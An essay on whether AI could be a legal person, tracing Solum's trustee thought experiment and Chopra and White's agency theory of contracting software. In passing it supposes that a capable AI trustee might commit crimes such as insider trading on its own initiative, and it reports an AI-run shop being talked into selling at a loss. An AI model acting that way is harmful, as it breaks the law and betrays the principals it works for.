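# Legal personhood for artificial intelligences: the arguments of Solum (1992) and Chopra and White (2011)

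## What a legal person is, and why moral rights are a separate question

A legal person is an entity that the law treats as having rights and duties. Adult humans, companies and states are legal persons, and some legal systems have extended the status to ships, temples and idols. A legal person can usually own property, sue and be sued in its own name. Lawyers have discussed for about half a century whether an artificial intelligence could be a legal person. Two works did much to shape the discussion, a 1992 essay by the American law professor Lawrence Solum and a 2011 book by Samir Chopra and Laurence White. Both treat legal personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that lawmakers and judges may grant for practical reasons, and both separate it from the question of what anyone morally owes a machine.

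### The two works

In *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences*, Solum (1992) wanted to make progress in a philosophical debate over whether artificial intelligence was possible. The software of the day was modest. Expert systems, which imitated a specialist's reasoning in one narrow field, covered subjects from petroleum geology to law. Wall Street firms used program trading, in which software triggers share purchases and sales based on market conditions. A chess program named Deep Thought had given the world's second-best human player a very tough game. Solum thought none of this gave a judge reason to take up the question of personhood, which he called "only theoretical".

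Chopra and White started from a problem that businesses already had. Their early paper *Artificial Agents* (2004) describes shopping websites that settle the terms of a sale with no employee involved, and eBay's automatic bidding, which raises a customer's offer step by step up to a chosen maximum. They expected "shopbots" that would gather prices and make purchases with very little human input. Chopra was then in the computer science department of Brooklyn College, and White worked for the Financial Services Authority, then Britain's financial regulator.

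*A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (Chopra and White, 2011) covers agency, contracts, knowledge and liability for harm before turning to personhood in its fifth and last chapter. Chopra and White use "artificial agent" to mean software that acts with some independence on behalf of a person or company. In *The Law of Artificial Agents*, Chopra describes the aim as a theory of legal agency "with or without legal personality" that also protects human interests. So they treat personhood as one option among several and do not assume that the law will need it.

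### Where the question came from

Solum believed that Christopher Stone, a law professor at the University of Southern California, was the first legal thinker to raise the question of legal personhood for AI. Stone (1972), in *Should Trees Have Standing?*, proposed legal rights for forests, rivers and oceans. In note 26, he confines his argument to natural objects but trusts the reader to see how it might apply to other things without rights, including "humanoids, computers, and so forth". Stone had brought environmental ethics into focus by asking whether a tree could have legal standing, and Solum hoped a legal question would do the same for the debate about AI.

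By 1992 several writers whom Solum did not cite had gone much further than Stone's aside. Harris (2022) traces their work in *The History of AI Rights Research*. In 1981 the political scientist Sam Lehman-Wilzig considered how the law might come to treat robots, borrowing from the law on defective products, dangerous animals, slaves and children. Marshal Willick, a practising attorney, argued in 1983 that courts would come to acknowledge computers as persons. Robert Freitas wrote about robot rights for a law students' magazine in 1985, and Chris Fields argued in 1987 that highly intelligent computer systems were more than tools. In 1988 Phil McNally and Sohail Inayatullah, planners with the Hawaii judiciary, saw a strong possibility that robots would have rights within 25 to 50 years.

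Solum's essay has nevertheless been cited far more often than the earlier work. Harris counted 628 citations for it, against 78 for Lehman-Wilzig and 82 for McNally and Inayatullah. Harris suggests that the most likely reason is professional standing, since Solum was a law professor writing in a law review, while the earlier writers were neither in legal academia nor in its mainstream journals. Harris also considers two other possible reasons, that the essay engages closely with objections and that it connects personhood to the more mundane matter of liability. These are conjectures. More than half of the citations date from 2018 to 2021, when academic interest in AI rights was growing fast. A respected journal may explain why lawyers knew of the essay, but not why so many of them cited it a quarter of a century later.

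### Who counts as a legal person

Solum takes his definition of a legal person from *The Nature and Sources of the Law* (1909) by the American jurist John Chipman Gray. Gray wrote that "person" often means a human being in ordinary speech, but that its technical legal meaning is "a subject of legal rights and duties". For Solum, asking whether an entity should be a legal person therefore means asking whether lawmakers can and should give it a particular set of rights and duties, with no further fact about personhood for them to discover.

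Scholars have since disagreed about the "and" in Gray's formula. Kurki (2023), in *Legal Personhood*, distinguishes those who require both rights and duties from those who require only one or the other. A New York court took the stricter view in 2014 when it refused to extend legal rights to chimpanzees because they cannot bear legal responsibilities. Kurki objects that infants cannot bear them either, and nobody wants to conclude that infants are not legal persons. The looser reading avoids that result, but it also makes personhood very easy to confer. A statute that placed one legal duty on a computer program would make the program a legal person, and we would still know very little about the rest of its legal position.

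Many legal persons are not human. Companies and government bodies are the familiar examples, and Gray added Roman temples and medieval church buildings. Admiralty law, the law of the sea, allows a court to proceed against a ship itself. Stone recounts an 1844 American case about the brig *Malek Adhel*, which pirates had seized and used without the owners' knowledge. The government condemned the ship and sold it. When the owners objected, Justice Joseph Story answered that the proceeding was against the vessel for its own offence, and that the owners' innocence made no difference.

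Hindu idols are another example. In *Pramatha Nath Mullick vs Pradyumna Kumar Mullick* (Shaw, 1925), the Privy Council, then the final court of appeal for British India, ruled on a family's dispute over the control and worship of its household idol. Indian courts already regarded a Hindu idol as a "juristic entity" that could take part in lawsuits, and whoever had charge of the idol looked after its interests. That arrangement fails when the people in charge are fighting each other over custody. According to Solum, who follows Stone, the court arranged for the idol to have its own counsel.

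The law has also often denied legal personhood to human beings. Chopra and White note that in Roman law the male head of a family held rights and duties on behalf of the household; his wife and children had them only indirectly, and his slaves were not legal persons at all. In 1858, Virginia's highest court struck down a provision in a will that let the dead man's slaves choose between freedom and public sale, because a slave had no legal capacity to choose anything, being in the eye of the law "not a person, but a thing". Until the middle of the nineteenth century, English law merged a married woman's legal personality into her husband's for most purposes. Kurki cautions that many scholars think the legal position of slaves was less clear-cut than such rulings suggest.

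Stone argued from this history that each extension of rights to a new kind of holder sounded odd, frightening or laughable beforehand, because people could see the rightless only as things for their own use. This is a good reason to distrust a first reaction of ridicule, but it doesn't show that any particular candidate should have rights. The slave and the wife were human beings with strong moral claims that the law ignored, whereas the company and the ship received their status because it was convenient to traders, investors and courts. A new candidate for personhood might resemble either pair, or neither.

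Legal persons do not all have the same rights and duties. A company can own land but cannot marry. Children cannot marry until they reach a certain age, and the law generally reserves voting and liability to imprisonment for humans. Some legal persons exercise their legal powers themselves, while companies and small children need others to act for them. Chopra and White later use this difference to distinguish two kinds of legal personality for machines. A simple yes or no therefore cannot settle whether an AI should be a legal person, because the answer has to specify which rights and duties the AI would have and who would act on them.

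### Gray's doubt

Gray was uneasy about the implications of his definition. He saw no point in placing a legal duty on a thing that can neither understand the law nor act on it. He thought even companies could be reduced to relations among the people who own and manage them, and he considered it a fiction to call anything without intelligence and will a person.

Solum finds legal rights for things easier to explain than legal duties. Giving a temple or a tree rights has a clear purpose, because a guardian can enforce them to protect it. He thinks a similar argument works for duties. If the law made a tree liable for the damage done by a falling branch, the tree would not understand, but someone would have a reason to get it trimmed.

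Drawing on a later book by Stone, Solum adds that lawmakers may give one entity the status of a person in order to confer rights on another. His example is a fetus, whose personhood might allow its parents to sue over an injury to it.

Both replies depend on a human being who is responsible for the thing and responds to the incentive. They answer Gray's objection for trees and ships, and would answer it for software with an attentive owner. They help less when the software acts with nobody watching, because the argument then depends on Gray's two conditions, intelligence and will. Philosophers of AI were disputing whether a machine could satisfy them.

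### Legal rights and moral rights

A moral right, in Solum's usage, is a claim that one individual has on others as a matter of morality, whether or not the law recognises it. Solum distinguishes such claims from legal personhood in note 36. American companies are legal persons with constitutional rights to free speech, due process and equal protection of the laws, but this does not establish whether they have moral rights of the same kind. Having a moral right does not imply having a legal one either, because lawmakers may have good reason not to write it into law. For example, enforcement through courts costs far more than social disapproval does.

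Solum describes his point as narrow. He denies that legal rights entail moral rights or the reverse, but he allows that the same considerations may bear on both. For example, an animal's capacity to suffer is a reason to think people owe it something, and also a reason for a legislature to pass a statute against cruelty. For an AI, the overlap depends on the right under discussion. A decision to let an AI hold property for someone else's benefit could rest entirely on cost and reliability. But if an AI claimed freedom from slavery for its own sake, it would be hard to discuss the claim without asking whether the AI had a life that mattered to it.

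Separating legal personhood from moral rights helps avoid two common errors. Companies are legal persons although they have no feelings, so a program's lack of feelings does not rule out legal personhood, contrary to what opponents of AI personhood sometimes argue. Granting a machine legal status also would not officially recognize that it has a mind, though enthusiasts may be tempted to see it that way.

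### Putting the philosophers' question to a judge

Solum replaces the question "can a machine think?" with questions a court would have to decide. He asks whether an AI could serve as a trustee, managing property for another person's benefit, and whether it could claim individual rights under the US Constitution. His first reason for the change is that a judge has to decide the case, so anyone making a philosophical claim must show what difference it would make to the outcome, which Solum calls its "cash value". His second reason, which he admits is more controversial, is that the law contains accumulated practical judgments about how the world works. An argument about AI that conflicts with settled decisions about companies, children or insane defendants should therefore be re-examined.

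The target was a debate about the Turing test. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a game in which a questioner exchanges typed messages with a human and a machine, both trying to pass for the human. Turing suggested that if the machine fools questioners about half the time, we can set aside the question of what "thinking" means. The philosopher John Searle replied with the Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese sits in a locked room and follows an English rule book so well that people outside take his written answers for a Chinese speaker's. Because the man still understands none of the exchange, Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding.

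Solum argues that Turing, by choosing a parlour game on which nothing depends, invited more thought experiments with nothing at stake. Searle's Chinese room objection has no practical weight for a court choosing a trustee, because Searle grants that the man in the room gives perfectly good answers, and a beneficiary wants good answers. But the objection could matter a great deal to a court hearing a claim to constitutional rights, since those rights protect beings who have ends of their own.

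The Turing test would have only a supporting role in such a trial. Solum thought the matter "too serious for a parlor game" to settle, although lawyers might question the AI in court or call experts to explain what passing the test meant. An AI should not lose fundamental liberties because it failed the test by revealing that it had never baked a cake, but it might lose them if it failed by showing no grasp of its own situation.

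A drawback of the method is that it assumes practical differences ought to be decisive. A philosopher can agree that a court need not settle whether a machine understands anything and still want to know whether it does. The appeal to the law's accumulated wisdom is weaker, because the Virginia ruling of 1858 was part of what the law accumulated. Solum concedes in a footnote that a rule's long survival shows that it did not bring down the society that enforced it, but does not show whether the society would have been better off without it.

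### The intentional stance

Courts cannot avoid mental words altogether, because contract and criminal law are full of them. A court may have to decide whether a party "intended" to sell, or whether a defendant "knew" the goods were stolen. Solum and Chopra and White all draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who gave the name "intentional stance" to predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as having beliefs and goals. Dennett argued in 1971 that some physical systems are so complex that we can hardly predict them in any other way. He added that it is much easier to decide whether this approach works for a machine than whether the machine can really think.

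Solum expected people to get used to attributing beliefs and goals to AIs in daily life. They would say that the AI driving their car "knows all the good shortcuts", and jurors who talked like that at home would have little patience in court with Searle's argument that computers don't understand anything. But he noted that this habit would not be enough to justify constitutional rights for AIs, since we also treat cats as having beliefs and goals and give them no such rights. Chopra and White apply the same approach more narrowly, to contracts. They argue that if a shop's software sends the buyer the correct details and updates the seller's records, a court has all the evidence of "intention" it needs for a contract, and they do not see how else judges could decide the point.

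Recent legal scholarship has kept the intentional stance without arguing for legal personhood. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, call the stance a practical necessity for dealing with contemporary AI. They offer factors for deciding when a court should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional under a particular legal doctrine, and they assign that conduct to the people or companies behind the system. On this approach, a program could "intend" a sale under contract law without having any rights or duties of its own.

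## An AI as trustee

A settlor creates a trust by transferring property to a trustee, who holds the legal title but must manage the property for someone else, the beneficiary, under terms the settlor sets. A woman might leave shares to a bank with instructions to pay the dividends to her son for life and then give the shares to his children. The bank owns the shares and can be sued if it mismanages them, so only a legal person can be a trustee. Solum made trusteeship his first test for an AI because it depends on competence, the capacity to carry out complex tasks.

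### Three stages

Solum built his scenario from software that people could already buy in 1992, such as trading programs and programs that paid household bills by modem. In the first stage, a program helps a human trustee run many simple trusts. It places orders for shares, pays the beneficiaries and files the tax returns. The human still makes the investment decisions and checks that the program has followed the terms of each trust.

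In the second stage, programs have become better investors than people. Trusts do worse when the trustee overrides the program, so settlors begin to require, in the trust's terms, that the trustee follow the program's advice. One person can now be the nominal trustee of tens of thousands of trusts, signing what the program prepares and charging a fee. Lawsuits need human attention at first, but as they become routine, the program starts to pick out letters that threaten legal action, assemble the records and draft a note to the lawyers.

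In the third stage, a settlor names the program as trustee instead of a human. The settlor may want to save the fee, or may worry that a human will embezzle the money or insist on bad investments. *Once Removed* (2025), from the American law firm McGuireWoods, suggests another motive, which is that a program trained on the settlor's own wishes would decide as the settlor would have.

American law had not settled whether an AI could itself serve as trustee, as in the third stage. The Restatement (Second) of Trusts, an influential summary of the law published in 1959, allowed people, governments and companies to serve as trustees. It even included infants and insane persons, although a Virginia court had removed an infant trustee in 1916. A company can be a trustee without being human, but human directors make its decisions. Solum therefore asked whether an AI could do the work by itself. He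 began with a simple trust that allows only publicly traded investments and gives explicit instructions for payments. The investing might not require a sophisticated program, because if share prices move at random, one well-diversified portfolio is as good as another. Finding out that a beneficiary has died could be harder, since a trustee may have to hire a private detective when cheques go uncashed.

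### Paying for mistakes

A trustee who loses money through carelessness has to make good the loss, and an AI has no money. Solum called this the responsibility objection. Even a good program might have a bug that makes it buy and sell the same shares repeatedly, running up brokers' fees. The beneficiaries might have a claim against the manufacturer, but Solum asked whether the AI itself could bear the liability. He proposed insurance. The main purpose of liability for carelessness is to compensate the victim, and insurance does that whether the trustee is a human or an AI. He thought an AI might even pay lower premiums than a human.

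This reply works best when failures are independent. Suppose, to use invented figures, that AIs run 10,000 trusts and that each trust has a 0.1% chance per year of losing $50,000. If the failures are independent, about ten trusts fail in an average year, at a total cost of $500,000, and an insurer with $1 million could pay every claim in more than 99.5% of years. Now suppose that all the trusts run on the same model and that the only danger is a single defect with a 0.1% chance per year of causing the loss in every trust at once. The average cost is still $500,000 a year, but it comes from a $500 million loss about once in a thousand years, with no losses in the other years.

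Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank has analysed this problem for AI entities in general. A post on Solum's website, Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026), presents the argument and labels it "Highly Recommended". When many entities depend on one model, a shared defect defeats the pooling of risk that insurance relies on. Capital rules may not help. Insurance regulation uses a standard that requires a firm to hold enough money to stay solvent with 99.5% probability. The $500 million loss in the example has a probability below 0.5%, so this standard would require no capital for it and give nobody a reason to prevent it.

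Zucca's other main concern is that AI entities cost almost nothing to create. An owner can split a business among thousands of them, each with very little money, so a capital requirement for each entity has little effect. The same problem could arise under the proposal in *How to Count AIs* (2026), which would attribute the acts of AI systems to special corporations. By default, the corporations' human owners would have limited liability, so creditors could not reach their personal assets. An owner who put each trust into its own corporation would risk very little on any one trust.

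Zucca thinks limited liability could still work if the law added up the liabilities of all entities under common control, and if developers had to pay for harm from defects in their models and hold capital to cover it. Developers would need to bear nearly all of the loss that the entities could not pay, whereas firms that package loans into securities must keep at least 5% of the risk. Solum's insurance reply therefore holds for a single AI trustee, or for many that fail independently, but it is incomplete for thousands of trustees running on one model unless the developer is also made to pay.

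### Punishing a program

Insurance may not cover deliberate wrongdoing, and an insurer cannot serve a trustee's prison sentence. Solum observes that courts can punish every kind of legal person that may now serve as a trustee. He says an AI might not qualify because courts could not punish it, and his answer to this objection depends on the purpose of punishment.

If the purpose of punishment is deterrence, the objection that an AI cannot be punished fails, because the program Solum has in mind cannot steal. That inability is a reason to prefer an AI trustee. But Solum admits in a footnote that someone could program an AI to steal, and that a sufficiently intelligent one might commit a crime on its own initiative, for instance by trading on inside information obtained from other AIs. This qualification is important because an AI able to exercise a trustee's judgment would be far more capable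 than a simple expert system, and it would be much harder to assume that it could not break the law.

On a theory of desert, courts punish wrongdoers because they deserve it. Solum finds it hard to make sense of a trust program deserving anything. One could conclude that the theory does not apply to the program, or that it implies the program should go unpunished because it lacks the qualities that make people deserving. On an educational theory, punishment shows the public that a trustee's duties are serious. Solum doubts that anyone would learn this from seeing a program switched off.

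*From Deep Blue to Deep Learning*, which later revisits the thought experiment, suggests that the objection may be too centred on humans. People need incentives to behave well, whereas engineers can alter a program directly. The essay lists monitoring and modifying the AI, cutting it off from the network, and deleting it without a backup as possible sanctions. These would protect future beneficiaries, which is much of what a court wants from a sanction, but they would not satisfy someone who thinks a thief deserves to suffer.

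Solum also compares AIs with companies, which can commit crimes even though it is far from certain that they can deserve punishment. A fine on a company falls on its shareholders, and a penalty on an AI might similarly fall on its owners. Trustees have also not always faced the threat of prison. Under the older common law, a trustee who took trust money was not guilty of larceny, because the trustee already held legal title to it. Solum still regards punishment as a deep problem, since our idea of a competent human being is tied to ideas of responsibility and desert. He claims only that an AI could satisfy some of the purposes of a trustee's liabilities.

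### Surprises, fairness and lawsuits

Solum's judgment objection is that a program can follow even elaborate rules without being able to exercise discretion. He tests the objection on three kinds of decision.

Circumstances may change so much that following the terms would defeat the purpose of the trust. In the Restatement's example, the terms direct the trustee to buy Imperial Russian government bonds, which are then repudiated after a revolution. A court will order the trustee not to buy them. A settlor can reduce this risk by drafting broadly, for example by allowing investments on any major stock exchange, but cannot foresee every event. The terms could also end the trust or bring in a new trustee when the AI cannot carry on. That works only if the AI recognises the problem, and Solum imagines one "cheerfully continuing to purchase Imperial Russian bonds" because they are so cheap. He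 adds an example based on a school whose neighbourhood had become too dangerous for its pupils. An AI trustee might keep running the school for fewer and fewer children, treating the rise in spending per pupil as an improvement.

The alternative is an AI that can handle the unexpected, which would require solving the frame problem: the difficulty of getting a program to work out which facts matter in a situation its designers did not anticipate. Solum thought AI would not have this ability soon. *From Deep Blue to Deep Learning* still concluded that a trustee would need nearly all human intellectual abilities, and cited a fatal crash in which a Tesla on autopilot failed to distinguish a white truck from a bright sky. Part of this is now out of date, because a current language model can explain, when asked, why the trustee should stop buying the Russian bonds. But a trustee must notice the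 problem without a prompt, perhaps after years of routine payments. An AI managing 10,000 trusts could do a great deal of damage even if it rarely missed such a problem.

Fairness between beneficiaries is a different difficulty. Suppose one beneficiary receives the income from a trust for life and another will receive the capital afterwards. If the first unexpectedly needs money, the trustee can produce more income by accepting slower growth, but this leaves less capital for the second. Trust law requires the trustee to be impartial but gives no formula for deciding such cases. Solum suggests using AIs for trusts with a single beneficiary, or writing terms that require the AI to refuse all requests for extra income. Both approaches avoid the decision and limit the trusts an AI can run, and the second would also deny money to people who really need it.

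The duty can be subtle. In *AI and trusteeship*, Brown gives the example of a 1987 English case about a company that owned a luxury hotel in Torquay. A widow had a right to 46/80 of the trust's shares, and the man who inherited from her asked the trustees to transfer them. Because a majority stake brings control of the company and is worth more per share than a minority stake, he would have received more than 46/80 of the value. The court had the shares sold on the open market instead. Brown considers such decisions beyond AI's current capabilities. But Brown argues from legal doctrine, not from tests of AI systems, and the court's reasoning is easy enough to state once someone has spotted the problem. The case is therefore better evidence that trustees need to spot such problems than that AI is unable to.

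A trustee involved in a lawsuit must decide when to settle and whether the lawyers are wasting the trust's money. Solum warns against romanticising human trustees, who often make these decisions badly. The law protects a trustee who chooses an adviser with reasonable care and relies on the advice. An AI could likewise follow its lawyers' advice, although lawyers are poor judges of whether they are charging too much. The trust's terms could end it as soon as anyone sued, but then the beneficiaries could not enforce their rights. A human could take over for the length of the case, or a court could appoint a guardian to represent the AI. The last two arrangements seem workable, but both require a human to be available for the hardest part of the job.

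### All or nothing

With such precautions, an AI might be competent to run very simple trusts. Solum thought the law would still not allow it to, because anyone with the legal capacity to run the simplest trust may also run the most complicated. He found no legal authority for a limited-purpose trustee, who could run only simple trusts that need little discretion. For any AI to serve, then, at least some AIs would have to be competent as general-purpose trustees, able to respond to new situations, treat beneficiaries fairly and make the decisions a client makes in a lawsuit. An AI that passed the Turing test would more than meet this standard, and a less capable one might meet it too, since a trustee does not have to be able to talk about unrelated subjects such as baseball.

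Lawmakers could create a legal category for limited-purpose trustees. Solum saw advantages in lower costs and less theft, but he would not allow AI trustees that could not respond to an unexpected lawsuit. Even a trustee with a narrow purpose needs discretion. Solum cites a New York case in which a trustee appointed only to hold an author's literary property still had to make decisions about copyrights and royalties.

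The idea of a partial status has gained support since then. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, argue that societies can separate the rights and responsibilities of personhood and fit them to particular problems. Some trust law already divides the trustee's job. Under the Utah Code's *Uniform Directed Trust Act* (2025), a settlor can give a "trust director" power over investments or payments. The trustee must take reasonable steps to follow the director's instructions and is not liable for doing so unless that would be wilful misconduct. The terms of a trust can divide responsibility between co-trustees similarly. A legislature could copy this model to give an AI the routine work and a human the rest. But Utah gives these powers to a "person" and holds a trust director to a trustee's duties, so the AI would need legal personhood first.

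### Is the human backup the real trustee?

Solum answers two versions of the objection that if a human has to take over whenever discretion is needed, the human was the trustee all along. The first is that discretion is the essence of trusteeship, to which he replies that legal concepts have no essence apart from the purposes people use them for. The second is that a trust needs someone who can exercise discretion in practice. He replies that an AI might run thousands of trusts and need a human for only a few, or for none. It would be strange to say that the real trustee of all the others was some unidentified person who had never dealt with them.

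Solum compares the AI to a friend of the settlor who agrees to look after a simple trust, on the understanding that someone else will take over if there is serious trouble. If no trouble comes and the friend runs the trust to the end, nobody would say that the real trustee was the unknown lawyer who might have stepped in. The comparison is convincing about who counts as the trustee, but less reassuring about the arrangement itself. We trust the friend to recognise serious trouble, and whether an AI would do so is the point in dispute.

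Solum concludes that a court deciding whether an AI can serve as a trustee should ask whether it can do the job, and that whether it has an inner mental life "is simply not a useful question in this context". He does not conclude that AIs should be trustees. Brown disagrees with his approach, arguing that trusteeship presupposes a human moral conscience. They would disagree about an AI that treated beneficiaries as fairly as a good human trustee but felt nothing. A beneficiary would get the same money and treatment from the AI as from the human, so Brown needs a further reason to think that conscience matters. One possible reason is that a trustee should be open to blame, which raises the difficulty about punishment again.

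### Delegation since 1992

Solum's second stage already raised a legal problem, because under the 1959 Restatement a trustee could not delegate the power to select investments. Solum thought a trustee could still follow an AI's advice, because the settlor could waive the rule in the trust's terms and because using a program was more like using an instrument than delegating the job to another person.

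A new Restatement reversed the rule against delegation in 1992, the year Solum's article appeared. Langbein (1994), in *Reversing the Nondelegation Rule of Trust-Investment Law*, explains that the rule dated from a time when trusts mostly held family land and a trustee had little to manage. Once trusts held portfolios of securities, ordinary trustees needed experts, and many only pretended to decide for themselves before doing what the experts recommended. The Uniform Prudent Investor Act, a model law that Langbein helped to draft and most states have adopted, now lets trustees delegate investment decisions if they take reasonable care in choosing the agent, setting the terms and reviewing the results. Trustees still may not delegate the whole trust, because they could then in effect resign and install a successor without a court's permission.

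An AI might qualify as an agent under these rules. Palkowski, in *From Prudent Man to Prudent Machine*, notes that the Act does not define "agent" and that no American statute expressly excludes AI. On this view, a trustee may delegate to an AI after investigating its record, limiting what it can do and continuing to monitor it, though an opaque system makes it harder to show that the choice was prudent. But the wording of the statutes gives some reason for doubt. Under West Virginia's version, *Delegation by trustee*, the agent owes the trust a duty of reasonable care and submits to the jurisdiction of the state's courts. A program can do neither unless it is already a legal person, so it seems easier to treat the company that supplies it as the agent. Brown reads English law similarly, as allowing trustees to delegate only to legal persons and letting software do operational work but not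 exercise a trustee's discretion.

The choice affects who pays for mistakes. A West Virginia trustee who delegates with proper care is not liable for what the agent does. The beneficiaries can sue the agent if it is a company, but they may have nobody to sue if it is a program with no assets or insurance.

American law thus allows something close to Solum's second stage, provided a human or a company supervises the AI. That condition may be hard to meet. A writer in Family Wealth Report warns that when an AI adjusts a portfolio too quickly for anyone to review its decisions, the human supervisor becomes "a legal fiction". Trustees may end up pretending to supervise their software, much as they pretended under the old rule to judge their advisers' recommendations independently.

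## Software that makes contracts and causes harm

A trustee who uses software already owes duties to the beneficiaries, but a shop that sells through software usually owes a customer very little until the two have a contract. In the shop's case, a court must therefore first decide whether the software has made one.

### The contracting problem

A contract needs two parties who agree on its terms and intend the agreement to be legally binding. Suppose a customer buys a laptop at three in the morning from a website that sets its own prices. The software is not a legal person, so the only possible parties are the customer and the shop. But nobody at the shop knows about the sale or its price, so it is hard to explain how the shop agreed to the terms or intended to be bound by them. Chopra and White called this the contracting problem in 2004.

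When a shop's software sells at a fixed price, the contract is fairly easy to explain, because the shop chose its terms in advance, like the owner of a vending machine. It is harder to explain when the software chooses the terms. Chopra and White compared five solutions, which differ mainly in who pays when the software goes wrong.

### A $2,000 laptop for $20

Suppose a shop's bot offers a $2,000 laptop for $20. A buyer pays, the bot confirms the sale, and the shop refuses to deliver. If there is a contract, the shop loses $1,980, whether it hands over the laptop or pays damages. Otherwise, the buyer only gets the $20 back.

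The simplest solution treats the bot as a tool. Whatever it does counts as the shop's act, even if nobody intended or predicted it. The shop bears the loss and the buyer can sue the shop, which may try to recover the money from the bot's designer. This is stricter than the rule for human staff, since an employer can sometimes disown a deal an employee made. Most proposals for legislation took this approach in 2004, and some businesses act as if it were the law. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) mentions a chief executive who used AI tools for customer service and honoured the wrong prices the tools gave.

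The second solution is modelled on prize competitions. Someone who announces a competition makes an offer to the whole world, and anyone who meets the conditions accepts it. Similarly, the shop might be offering to honour whatever contracts people make through its bot. Chopra and White would read a limit into this offer, so that it excludes terms the buyer could not reasonably expect the shop to accept. A price of $20 is well outside the limit, so the buyer bears the loss and can claim only the return of the $20.

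The third solution relies on the objective theory of contract, which is dominant in American law. A court asks what a party's words and conduct would lead a reasonable person to believe, and ignores what the party privately thought. A shop that runs a sales bot gives people good reason to believe it means to sell, even while its staff are asleep, but not that it means to sell a new laptop for $20. The buyer therefore has no claim to the laptop and again bears the loss.

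Under the fourth solution, the bot is the shop's legal agent but not a legal person. A human agent can bind a principal only within the authority that the principal has given the agent (actual authority) or has led outsiders to believe the agent has (apparent authority). If the shop has told the bot never to sell below $1,500, the bot has no actual authority to sell for $20, and the price is too strange for apparent authority, so the shop can disown the sale. The buyer cannot sue the bot, but Chopra and White thought the buyer might have a claim against its designer under product liability law. That claim looks weak, because the buyer has lost only a bargain and product liability mainly covers injury and damage to property.

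The fifth solution makes the bot a legal person as well as an agent. The shop still avoids the loss, but the buyer can now sue the bot, because an agent who makes a deal implicitly promises that it has the authority to do so and must compensate the other party if it does not. The bot might then sue its designer. But the promise does not protect a buyer who knows that the agent lacks authority, and even an innocent buyer would recover nothing from a bot without money.

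### Autonomous and erratic behaviour

Some early critics thought the second and third solutions would fail once software set terms by itself, since nobody can assent to terms they cannot foresee. Chopra and White replied that these critics confused autonomy with unpredictability. A good employee makes many decisions that the employer never hears about, but stays within well-understood limits. A bot that cuts the price to $1,800 to match a competitor is autonomous in this way, and its sale should bind the shop, while a bot that asks for $20 is erratic.

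The distinction works well here because the buyer can see the error in the price. But software may go wrong in ways that the other party cannot see. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) cites a shopping bot that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43, including taxes and fees. The customer might find this absurd, but to the seller it would look like an ordinary order. An operator's protection therefore depends on whether the other party should have noticed the error, however erratic the software was. Some cases fall in between. Desai and Riedl mention an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic let its model run a small shop, and people persuaded it to sell things at a loss. A customer who talks a bot into a discount may think the deal is genuine, as with a human salesperson, but suspect that the owner would not approve.

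Chopra and White left to economists the question of who should bear the risk of erratic software. A reasonableness test seems a sensible compromise because each side bears the errors it can most easily catch. The shop can set price limits and test its bot, and buyers can recognise a ridiculous price.

### The case for agency law

In 2004 Chopra and White expected courts to keep treating software as a tool for some time, and perhaps to adopt an agency analysis as software became more sophisticated. In a later article they argued that a limited form of legal agency was the most satisfying solution, partly because it gives operators better protection from liability.

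Chopra and White use the example of the Roman slave to answer the objection that only a person can have the legal power to consent to a contract for someone else. The slave was not a legal person but could make contracts on the master's behalf, so a legal system can grant the power to bind others without granting personhood. The example does not show that software should have this power, and the slave could understand the deal, which a simple sales program cannot.

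Chopra and White answer three other objections. The first is that some legal systems require a contract between agent and principal, which software could not enter. Anglo-American law requires only that the principal be willing to be bound by the agent's acts. The second is that software cannot exchange promises. They reply that a shopping website does what is needed more reliably than the telephone clerks it replaces, and that courts should take the intentional stance towards it. The third objection, about mental capacity, is harder to answer. An agent does not need full legal capacity, since children can make contracts for adults even when they cannot make them for themselves. But an agent must be of sound mind and understand the nature of the act, and Chopra and White concede that the law would have to adapt this rule for software without human-like intelligence.

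The Restatement (Third) of Agency (2006), the agency-law counterpart of the Restatement of Trusts, takes the opposite position. It defines agency as a relationship between two persons in which the agent consents to act and owes the principal a duty of loyalty. Powell's *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents* explains that "person" here means a legal person. The Restatement classes computer programs with animals and inanimate objects, as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them".

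This rule is less secure than it looks. The Restatement qualifies its statement about programs with the words "at present", and Kolt (2026) notes in *Governing AI Agents* that the Restatement cites only one article in support and ignores earlier opposing work. That article, from 2000, described a machine that simply responds to its programming and to outside inputs. Powell argues that this description fits automated systems but not autonomous ones, which can deal with unanticipated events. But Powell accepts that an agent must be a person, and therefore wants to recognise autonomous systems as persons, a step that Chopra and White were trying to make unnecessary.

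### Why contracts do not require AI personhood

Chopra and White concluded in 2004 that the contracting problem "is not enough, on its own" to justify making software a legal person. The other solutions already explain why ordinary sales are binding. Personhood would also let buyers sue the software for acting without authority, but people rarely rely on such claims against human agents, so buyers would lose little without them.

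Personhood would also create new problems. If many copies of a program communicate with each other, it is unclear whether they are one person or many. Other writers had proposed a "Turing register", similar to a register of companies, which would list artificial agents and their principals, but its costs might exceed its benefits. An artificial agent that could be sued would also need assets. Chopra and White suggested that it might earn them by working for its operator or for users, but it would be simpler to leave the operator liable.

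### What software knows

Agency law also affects what a principal is taken to know. When a customer gives a notice to an agent who has authority to receive it, the notice counts as given to the principal. Courts often treat the principal as knowing other information that an agent learns at work. Suppose several customers tell a shop's chatbot that a laptop battery has overheated, but no employee reads the messages and the shop keeps selling the model. A later lawsuit might depend on whether the shop "knew" of the danger.

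In *Attribution of Knowledge to Artificial Agents and Their Principals*, Chopra and White (2005) give a pragmatic analysis of when an artificial agent knows something and when its principal can be said to know it too. They returned to the subject in the third chapter of their 2011 book. They take a similar approach to privacy in *Privacy and Artificial Agents, or, Is Google Reading My Email?*, arguing that whether your privacy has been invaded depends on what the program reading your email is able and empowered to do, even if no person reads it. On this view, a filter that deletes spam and keeps no record of it is very different from a program that can report a message to an insurer.

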